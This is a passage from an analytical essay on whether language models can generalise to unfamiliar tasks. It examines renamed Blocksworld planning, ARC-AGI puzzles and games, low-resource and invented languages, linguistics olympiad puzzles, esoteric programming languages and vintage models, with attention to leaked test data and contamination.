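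Kambhampati's group predicted in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that if o1 could combine reasoning steps, giving it a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld should greatly narrow the gap. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) ran a similar test in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. They asked two reasoning models to work out what a set of confusing names meant, and then to plan using their own translations. On Blocksworld, both models' success rates rose by more than 20 percentage points but remained about 30 points below their rates with the original names. Incomplete translations may account for some of the remaining gap. The improvement suggests that the models could often interpret the names and often plan, but were worse at doing both at once.

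Length could also explain why renaming makes problems harder. Models split unusual strings into many tokens, so random names make both the problem and its plan longer. This cannot explain GPT-4's failure on Mystery Blocksworld, where the new names are short, common words such as "feast" and "pain". Obadinma and Zhu also found, in a grid navigation task, that the sets of names that caused failures were not longer or more unusual than the others. Length could still matter in tasks with hundreds of randomly named objects, and using single letters as names would show how much.

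The words in Mystery Blocksworld have their own meanings, which could also interfere. If interference were the main problem, misleading names should do more harm than random ones. The table gives the percentage of small Blocksworld problems that each of six models solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
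| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 55 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 72 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 48 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 41 | 21 |

Random names lowered scores at least as much as misleading ones, except for DeepSeek-R1, where misleading names did one point more harm. The comparison is imperfect for the last four models, which Obadinma and Zhu tested. They used English words as random names, and these can mislead too. A small language model invented their misleading names, some of which may have hinted at the original meanings. But in *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly has a language model propose and repair plans, the version with misleading words was the hardest for Qwen3-32B and made its reasoning longer.

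Heavy training on the ordinary version can cause a different kind of interference. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned for planning that solved none of the obfuscated Blocksworld problems. It tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld, as a model reciting a learned solution would. The obfuscated problems kept much of the original phrasing and layout, which may have prompted this behavior.

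The parts of a problem can also be given new names that are still meaningful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, rewrote Blocksworld as a problem about moving nodes in a graph. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve very large problems in this form, though it began to fail occasionally when the new tower needed about 90 blocks, fewer than in the ordinary version. Bohnet and colleagues see this as evidence of genuine reasoning about structure. But the new version uses terms such as "leaf", "root" and "detach", which are familiar to programmers and describe the moves accurately. The result shows that the model can solve the problem without any mention of blocks, but random strings are a stronger test of whether it needs meaningful names.

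### Whether the disguise has leaked

*PlanBench* has been public since 2022, and Mystery Blocksworld uses a fixed set of substitutions, so a model could have learned from the published problems and solutions that "feast" means "unstack". Its Mystery score would then partly measure memory. To check for this when testing o1, Kambhampati's group replaced the fixed substitutions with random strings, and o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%.

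A leak would produce such a drop, but so would other causes. The group also changed the prompt from plain sentences to the formal language that planners read. GPT-4 had done worse in that format even with ordinary names, solving 106 problems instead of 210 when given no example. Three of the four models that Obadinma and Zhu tested also did worse with random names than with misleading ones, even though the misleading names were newly invented. A better check would keep the problems and format the same and compare the published names with new, equally misleading ones.

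New random names, like those Corrêa and colleagues used, make a memorised list of substitutions useless. Their tasks were also new, so a model is unlikely to have seen the plans that solve them. But renaming doesn't change the rules of Blocksworld, and a model may have learned methods for solving it from the many published solutions.

Developers could also train models on disguised problems. *PlanBench* includes code that produces new disguises, and a program can check every plan, so the problems would suit reinforcement learning. This would be training on the test task, but it might also teach a model to follow stated rules whatever the names are, a much more general skill than remembering that "feast" means "unstack". Researchers have to change the rules as well as the names to find out how far that skill extends.

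## Puzzles and games with invented rules

Blocksworld prompts include the rules, but in François Chollet's ARC puzzles the solver has to infer a new rule each time from a few examples. Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and a collection of games, ARC-AGI-3, in 2026, each after models had begun to do well on the previous version.

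### Finding the rule

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive digits in place of the colours that people see. In the invented example below, 0 is black, 3 is green, 6 is magenta and slashes separate the rows.

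| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 300 / 000 / 000 | 300 / 300 / 300 |
| Example 2 | 000 / 060 / 000 | 000 / 666 / 000 |
| Example 3 | 003 / 000 / 600 | 003 / 003 / 663 |
| Test | 000 / 006 / 030 | ? |

A green cell fills its column, a magenta cell fills its row, and green covers magenta where they cross, so the answer is 030 / 636 / 030. The solver needs only basic ideas about objects and shapes, not school knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden puzzles and between them solved every one.

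ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several rules or steps in each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable, but a typical person might not solve them all.

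ARC Prize makes some of its puzzles public so that researchers can study and train on them. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which has a small risk of leaking because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. It keeps a fully private set for its annual contest, and reports leading scores only on these two hidden sets.

Scores on the hidden sets have risen quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

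### What raised the scores

The first large improvement came when models began to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had begun to solve such puzzles in late 2024, while models that answer without reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. A model that reasons can propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails. But the amount of reasoning a model does is a poor guide to how much a puzzle requires. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and its slower Deep Think version used 138,000.

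Software around the model can add more rounds of proposing and testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a system built by the company Poetiq that has a model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program and corrects its errors. The system can check each program against the puzzle's examples, because a program that does not reproduce them must be wrong. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The model's weights stayed the same, so the extra 23 points cannot have come from further training. But Poetiq had designed the system for ARC, so some of the credit belongs to its engineers.

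Practice on similar puzzles is the third source of gains. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, attempt them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team trained the model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it again on each test puzzle's examples before it answered.

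Small networks can solve some ARC puzzles through preparation alone, without any general knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network trained from scratch in an hour and a half that scored 44% and 7% on the same two tests. Vakde says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short rules.

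CompressARC, another entry from 2025, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It could not have retrieved those solutions from earlier puzzles, because it had not trained on any. But its designers had seen earlier puzzles, and Chollet's condition that a task should be new to the developer as well as to the system applies here too.

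The 2026 contest gives the clearest evidence that programs can be well practised at a type of question even when the questions themselves are new. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner reached 91.25%. The winning programs can run offline and the puzzles had never been public, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the scores. But the teams had built their programs for exactly this kind of puzzle, and keeping test puzzles secret doesn't prevent training on the same task.

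### Colours that nobody had mentioned

ARC Prize noticed a sign of such practice when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt gave the grids as digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", using the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because in the well-known colour numbering used by computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, so a model relying on that convention would have named different colours. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data was well represented in Gemini's training. It believes that models are now overfitting to the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 format, but says it cannot tell whether developers intended this or how much it helps.

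A model could have learned the colours from the public puzzle files, which have been online since 2019, and from the many discussions of them, so the observation does not mean that any hidden puzzle had leaked. Knowing that 3 is green helps little in finding a rule, but the model may also have had practice with similar puzzles. A model that has seen thousands of ARC solutions has learned which rules puzzle designers like, such as filling columns or letting one colour cover another, and can try those first. To measure this benefit, a researcher could compare the model's results on the usual puzzles with its results on puzzles built from rules that no public ARC puzzle resembles. Changing the digits would not be enough, because it would remove the cue but leave the model's knowledge of common rules intact.

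ARC Prize concludes more broadly that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge of a subject, while a person's is not. This seems to overstate the difference, because familiar content also helps people reason. Still, if the public and hidden puzzles use the same few hundred ideas, a model with enough practice may have little left to infer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games made by an in-house studio. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way to reach the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

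The studio avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", which would favour players with particular knowledge. It also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical test of whether two games were too alike, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each need a 400-line program would be too alike if a single 400-line program could solve both.

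ARC Prize also made a smaller share of its tasks public. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, but only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are split evenly between the semi-private and private sets. They are harder than the public games and mostly use different mechanics, so a developer who studies the public games learns the format but few of the rules used in the others.

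The score depends on how many actions a model takes. For each level it completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first attempt. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 therefore gets 1%. The formula caps the credit for beating people at slightly more than full marks, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a model matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is

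(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%

The forum commenter momom2 objects that the human baseline is noisy and that squaring penalizes below-human play for no good reason. Squaring does make middling play look worse, but it cannot explain the scores at launch in March 2026, when the leading models made almost no progress and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5%. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays by writing programs, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the first level has 1/28 of the weight. If the hidden games are about as long, a model that finished only the easy first level of each, as efficiently as people, would have scored 3.6%.

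ARC Prize contrasted those scores with the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the two figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if at least two of them finished. A game that each person had only a 30% chance of finishing would still pass that filter 85% of the time. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, though no doubt far above 0.5%.

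### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores in percent on the semi-private sets. "Standard" and "adapted" refer to the software that passes each screen to the model and returns its move to the game.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
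| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, while Faisal gives 81.2%. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for the model without naming the set-up. The scores it lists for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from adapted runs, so Fable's probably does too.

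In the standard set-up, a model can keep the notes it writes in its replies but loses its hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI objected to this in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses older material when it becomes too long. With this set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had passed the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same set-up for everyone, without any company's special settings. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores both with and without such settings.

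The adapted set-up gives the model a better memory of its own thinking, which human players already have, but no hints about the games. The adapted score is therefore better evidence of whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules, because the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum on the standard set-up. On the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning effort set to none. The rise from the launch scores to 100% in November reflects both better models and better software. On the standard set-up alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to about 80%.

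Software can also supply strategy, which is harder to justify. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general game-playing software while looking at only three public games, then tested it on the rest. A system from Duke University let the model run Python code over its record of past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such software do not carry over to unseen games, but its own example is less clear. The game with the large gain was not one of the three the researchers had been shown, so the software did carry over to some new games, though not to others.

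### New games, possibly a familiar kind

GPT-6 Astra's play is hard to describe as recall. In one game it invented a shorthand for the state of the board, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built a maze solver for another game, added combat rules when it met guards, modelled the moving patrols and wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. Maze search is a textbook method that was surely in the training data, but the model had to learn the game's rules by playing it.

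With the adapted software at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that found solutions by trial and error would need far more actions. The winning program in a 2025 preview contest, which learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those, scored 12.58%.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the model. ARC Prize paid its participants a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to save moves. Thinking also does not count as an action, so a person who presses a key to see what happens uses up a move, while a model can spend thousands of tokens deciding whether to press it. That thinking was expensive. The maximum-effort run cost roughly $315 per game, if its total cost is spread evenly over the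 55 semi-private games.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the ARC-AGI-3 score, unlike Chollet's formula, counts only experience gained inside the game, not earlier training. Developers have known the format since the preview in July 2025, and they could have generated large numbers of similar games for reinforcement learning. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Its analysis of GPT-6 Astra does not discuss whether the model was trained on such games.

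The contest results suggest that preparation helps a great deal, even on hidden games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes an earlier winning entry in which the same team presented each game as an interactive coding problem and had a small open model play by writing and running Python. A team that expects this kind of game can evidently score high without one of the strongest general models.

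Scores on the two tests also diverge more than we would expect if both measured only the ability to infer rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score similarly on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but far apart on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Practice with similar games could produce this difference, as could different software or a weakness at keeping track of hundreds of moves, which static puzzles don't test.

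Even after heavy practice, a model could not simply retrieve these solutions. Practice might teach it to press each key once, watch what moves and look for something that resembles a target, but it would still have to work out the rules of a hidden game whose mechanics differ from those of the public ones. The results are good evidence that current models can infer rules that appear nowhere in their training data, at least in small games, but much weaker evidence that a model could do so in a format its developers had not anticipated. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and says the key question is how robust its ability is. ARC Prize also stops short of calling it general intelligence, noting that the games in its test are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations.

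Models barely improved with practice at Epoch AI's long board game, which supports that caution. The game requires planning over a much longer period than ARC-AGI-3 does, and a player can know all the rules and still play badly. This suggests that discovering how a game works and getting better at it through practice are separate abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 mostly measures the first.

A model's first scores on a new format, before anyone can prepare for it, come closest to the test Chollet had in mind. o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the leading models of March 2026 scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But these first scores make models look less general than they are, because ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. A format that models could handle at once would probably never have become a benchmark. A fairer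 test of transfer would also include formats chosen without first checking whether models fail at them. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to require new ideas, in early 2027.

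## Invented and rarely written languages

A model can't work out by reasoning alone that "bal" means "dog" in Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, so the word has to be in its training data or its prompt. If a language is absent from the training data, researchers can put everything the model needs into the prompt, such as a dictionary, a grammar or some translated sentences, and measure how much the model learns from them. A language is also much larger than an ARC-AGI-3 game, with thousands of words and many interacting rules.

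The model's training data still covers many other languages and many descriptions of how languages work, so the model has already learned about features such as plurals and verb endings. These tests therefore measure how well a model learns a new system of a familiar kind.

### One grammar book

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The model receives a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 translated sentences, and must translate 50 short sentences in each direction. Kalamang has virtually no web presence, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on long prompts that reuses the test. But the grammar is online, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, so a model's training data may include it.

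A person who did not speak Kalamang also took the test and did better than the 2023 models. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, object that this person could learn from the test sentences while translating them, which would make the human score too high. To find out which part of the book helped the models, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the translated examples and the grammar explanations separately. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one.

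| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The low scores in the first row suggest that Gemini had learned little or no Kalamang in training, even if it had seen the grammar. The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but produced 85% of its benefit for translation into Kalamang and all of it for translation from Kalamang. Gemini did worse with the explanations than with a bare word list when translating into Kalamang, and about as well when translating from it. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Even the explanations supply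 some vocabulary, because they quote Kalamang words.

A small translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's translated sentences, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. A model can therefore reach this score without being able to study a grammar. Gemini did learn something new from its prompt, but much of that learning may have been finding words and copying the pattern of a similar sentence.

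Many of the examples themselves contain grammatical information, in glosses that break each word into parts and label them. In the gloss for "sor=at", for instance, "sor" is "fish" and "at" marks the object of the verb. When translating into Kalamang, Gemini scored 26.6 with translated sentences that had no glosses and 33.7 when the glosses were added. The glosses made no difference when it translated into English. Gemini seems to have got much more from grammatical information attached to an example than from the same kind of information in a paragraph of explanation.

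Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that suit a grammar book better. When Gemini had to write the glosses itself, it labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the book's examples and 40.1% with the whole book. With the examples and a list of standard grammatical features in place of the book's explanations, it scored 46.1%. They take this as a sign that models can use grammar when it is presented in the right form, but a gain of 0.7 points over the examples alone, on 97 sentences, could easily be chance.

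The test may have understated how useful the explanations could be, for two reasons. Visser wrote the grammar for linguists rather than learners, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is a cheap model from before companies sold reasoning models. Reasoning should help a model follow a written rule through several steps.

### A language made for the test

Liu and colleagues gave reasoning models Camlang, a language that no training data could contain. They worked with a team of linguistics students to construct it and write a grammar book and a dictionary of 1,511 entries. Each of its features exists in some human language, but no known language combines them all. For example, the vowels in a word have to match, as in Turkish, and some consonants change when words join, as in Welsh. Four students translated 207 sentences over three rounds to find gaps and contradictions in the rules.

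Camlang can express a clause in one word. "Lichéwcymyśür", for example, has seven parts and means "when you are answering". Joining the parts unchanged would give "lixcéwcemasjur", but the sound rules change nearly all of them. To look the word up, a reader has to undo these changes to find the root, "cew", which means "answer".

The team translated questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that is easy for models in English. They gave both the models and a human participant the grammar and the dictionary.

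| | English | Camlang |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 47% |
| All models tested | 85–98% | 21–47% |
| One person | – | 87% |

Each question has five possible answers, so the weakest model did no better than guessing. The single participant's score of 87% shows that the grammar and dictionary contain enough to answer most of the questions, though one person's result can't show how well people usually learn Camlang.

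Liu and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that most correct answers came from matching words to the dictionary, with little analysis of the grammar. GPT-5's analyses were more often incomplete than wrong. Word matching can work on questions about everyday life, because somebody who recognizes only "milk", "cold" and "keep" can guess that the answer is a fridge. GPT-5's score of 47% may therefore overstate how much grammar it learned.

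The test could also understate a model's ability. A model that understands every rule but makes mistakes when undoing the sound changes will look up the wrong root and seem not to know the vocabulary. A version of the test with every word already split into its dictionary forms would show how many errors arise at that step. The team calls these results preliminary, and the strongest model it tested was GPT-5.

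### Olympiad puzzles in a new spelling

In linguistics olympiads, school students compete to work out the rules of a language they have probably never seen, using a few translated words or sentences instead of a grammar book. They need no knowledge of the language, but a model may have some and could then answer without solving the puzzle. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage from 82 British olympiad puzzles by changing the spelling of the puzzle language.

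In the invented example below, each letter in the first version always becomes the same letter in the second, so every k becomes m and every a becomes i.

| Meaning | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| stone, stones | kipa, kipana | muri, muriki |
| river, rivers | solu, solunu | leno, lenoko |
| bird, birds | mure, ? | posa, ? |

In the original spelling, the plural adds n and repeats the word's last vowel, so the answer is "murene". In the new spelling, it adds k and repeats the last vowel, which gives "posaka". The reasoning is the same, but someone who already speaks the language would know only the first answer.

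The letters can't change at random, because many puzzles depend on how sounds are related. The Turkish ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, and has two more forms for the other vowels. A new spelling can swap one of these pairs of vowels for another but must keep each pair together, or the pattern would be much harder to see. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle and used them to make up to six new versions of it. They also left some recognizable borrowed words unchanged when solvers might need them as clues.

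The best models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly, but none exceeded 48% with the new spellings. GPT-5, which scored 48%, got 81% on the easiest puzzles and 31% on the hardest. If each puzzle is scored only on the spelling where GPT-5 did worst, its score falls to 29%. Part of that drop would occur even if the spelling made no difference, because a model that answers inconsistently usually scores lower on the worst of six attempts than it does on average.

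Some of the 11-point gap may also come from the unfamiliar spelling making the puzzles harder. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them. Khouja and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 172 people who spoke only English. Each had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy puzzles, in either the original or the new spelling. Scores were about 6 points lower with the new spelling, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and many participants scored close to zero with either spelling.

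If the spelling alone also lowers models' scores by about 6 points, then knowledge of the languages explains only about 5 of the 11 points. This is a rough estimate, because the effect of the spelling may be larger on harder puzzles. But on the six puzzles in the trial, the reasoning models' scores fell about as much as people's did. The team had chosen languages for which Google Translate would be no help, so the models probably had little knowledge of them. On the puzzles about Japanese, Finnish and Italian, where models have good knowledge of the language, the new spelling lowered scores by 57 to 59 points.

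To separate knowledge of a language from having seen the puzzle, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had yet put online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 25% to 20% with the new spelling, and GPT-4o's fell from 16% to 9%. They also removed the translated examples, which makes a puzzle impossible to solve by reasoning. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions in the original spelling and 2% in the new one. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

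### Gold-medal puzzles

Later models have done much better on new olympiad puzzles. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were still unpublished. Members of the official jury marked some of the answers much as they mark contestants' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score was 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

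The puzzles kept their real spelling, so knowing the languages could have helped. But these were obscure languages such as Komnzo and Iquito, and the models that knew them best did not score highest on the puzzles. In a four-option multiple-choice test, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out real words from the five languages 75% of the time, and Opus 4.8 only 52.5%. Scored by an automatic measure, GPT-5.6 Sol got 52.2 on the puzzles and Opus 4.8 got 75.1.

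Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background from the puzzles, and most scores changed by no more than chance could explain. The clear exception was Yélî Dnye, where the average fell by 5.8 points. The name was a clue, because "dnye" means "language" and one question asked for the meaning of "nkéli dnye" ("English language").

Opus 4.8 must therefore have inferred most of what it needed from the puzzles. It may still have learned in training how to approach them, since past puzzles and their solutions are public, and contestants prepare with them too. The results are like the later ones on ARC-AGI-3, where models worked out new rules in a format their developers could have anticipated.

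The jury also found that the models' analyses were less coherent than those of human contestants. The models sometimes explained the same feature differently in two parts of a puzzle, and they all missed a vowel that marks a past tense in Komnzo. The inconsistency may partly come from the set-up, which required a separate explanation with every task. Most models that could translate Komnzo into English had trouble translating into Komnzo, which requires getting every part of a word right.

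### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Reading and writing also differ in programming, where a computer can check the result. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 problems, from adding two whole numbers to classical algorithms, and counts a program as correct only if it passes six tests. The best of the five models solved all 80 in Python. The models then had to solve the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges, with the language's documentation included in the prompt.

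The table gives the best score by any model. In the last column, the models received the results of running their program and had up to five rounds to correct the program.

| Language | What programs consist of | Projects tagged on GitHub | Documentation only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
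| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, read in any direction | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The models solved only problems from the easiest group of 20. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, whereas 16 examples had greatly raised GPT-4's score on base-nine addition. Feedback helped GPT-5.4 most in Befunge-98, where it solved nine problems with feedback and seven with eight independent attempts, so part of the benefit may come from trying again. Having a second model comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

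A program can fail because the model did not learn the language's rules, or because it knew them but slipped while carrying out a long, awkward construction. Sharma and Chopra examined how GPT-5.4's programs failed when the model had only the documentation. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% were invalid, and the most common problem was that a program ran but gave the wrong output. They conclude that models fail to learn the syntax of the rarest languages and fail to translate the algorithm into the less rare ones.

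Their own counts don't quite fit this explanation. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, but the models never solved a problem in it. Brainfuck has 24 times as many as Befunge-98, and the models did worse in it. The awkwardness of the languages may explain these differences better. Befunge-98 has commands that read a number and add two numbers. Brainfuck has neither. To add the number in one memory cell to the number in the cell before it, a programmer writes

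`>[-<+>]<`

which moves to the second cell, then repeatedly takes 1 from it and adds 1 to the first until the second is empty. Before that, the program has to read each number as separate digits and assemble them, and afterwards it has to turn the sum back into digits. Adding two numbers is one of the easy problems in the set, but it is a substantial piece of work in Brainfuck. The problems are the same in every language only in the sense that a solution exists.

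A model may write invalid code even if it has learned a language's rules. GPT-5.4's Whitespace programs often failed because they contained visible characters, which the interpreter rejected, although standard versions of the language ignore them. A model could understand every Whitespace command and still lose track of a long row of invisible characters. Sharma and Chopra say that the way models split text into tokens does not explain the score of zero. Researchers could check this more directly by letting the model write a letter for each space, tab and line break, and using a program to convert the letters.

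Researchers could test knowledge of the rules separately by showing a model a finished program and asking what it prints. They could also let the model write a Python program that produces the Brainfuck code, as a human programmer might, which none of the set-ups in *EsoLang-Bench* allowed. A model that succeeded would understand Brainfuck well enough to translate into it, though it would be relying on Python and on standard methods for building translators. Running code made a large difference to GPT-4 on shuffled alphabets, so it could matter here too.

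The study has no human control group, and few Python programmers could write correct Brainfuck from a manual without running their code. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and more recent ones may do better. The scores show that skill in Python does not carry over automatically to a language with the same computing power, but they can't show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliarity. A model whose training text ends in 1930 could be tested on Python instead, which would be unfamiliar to it and is far less awkward to write than Brainfuck.

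## Models trained only on historical text

Researchers call a language model trained only on historical text a vintage language model. If its training text ends in 1930, before digital computers existed, it cannot include a Python program, a programming textbook or a reworded version of a programming exercise. With most models, researchers have to estimate how far a task lies from the training data. With a vintage model, they know that anything invented after the cutoff date is absent from the data, provided that no newer text slipped in.

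Several groups have built vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish ones and also lists Ranke-4B, a set of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens. The largest by April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

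As a control, they also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web pages. If the two models differ in some ability, the difference should come from their training text.

### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and their modern counterparts on HumanEval, the test of short Python programs. Each prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function and a description of what it should do. They scored the models by pass@100.

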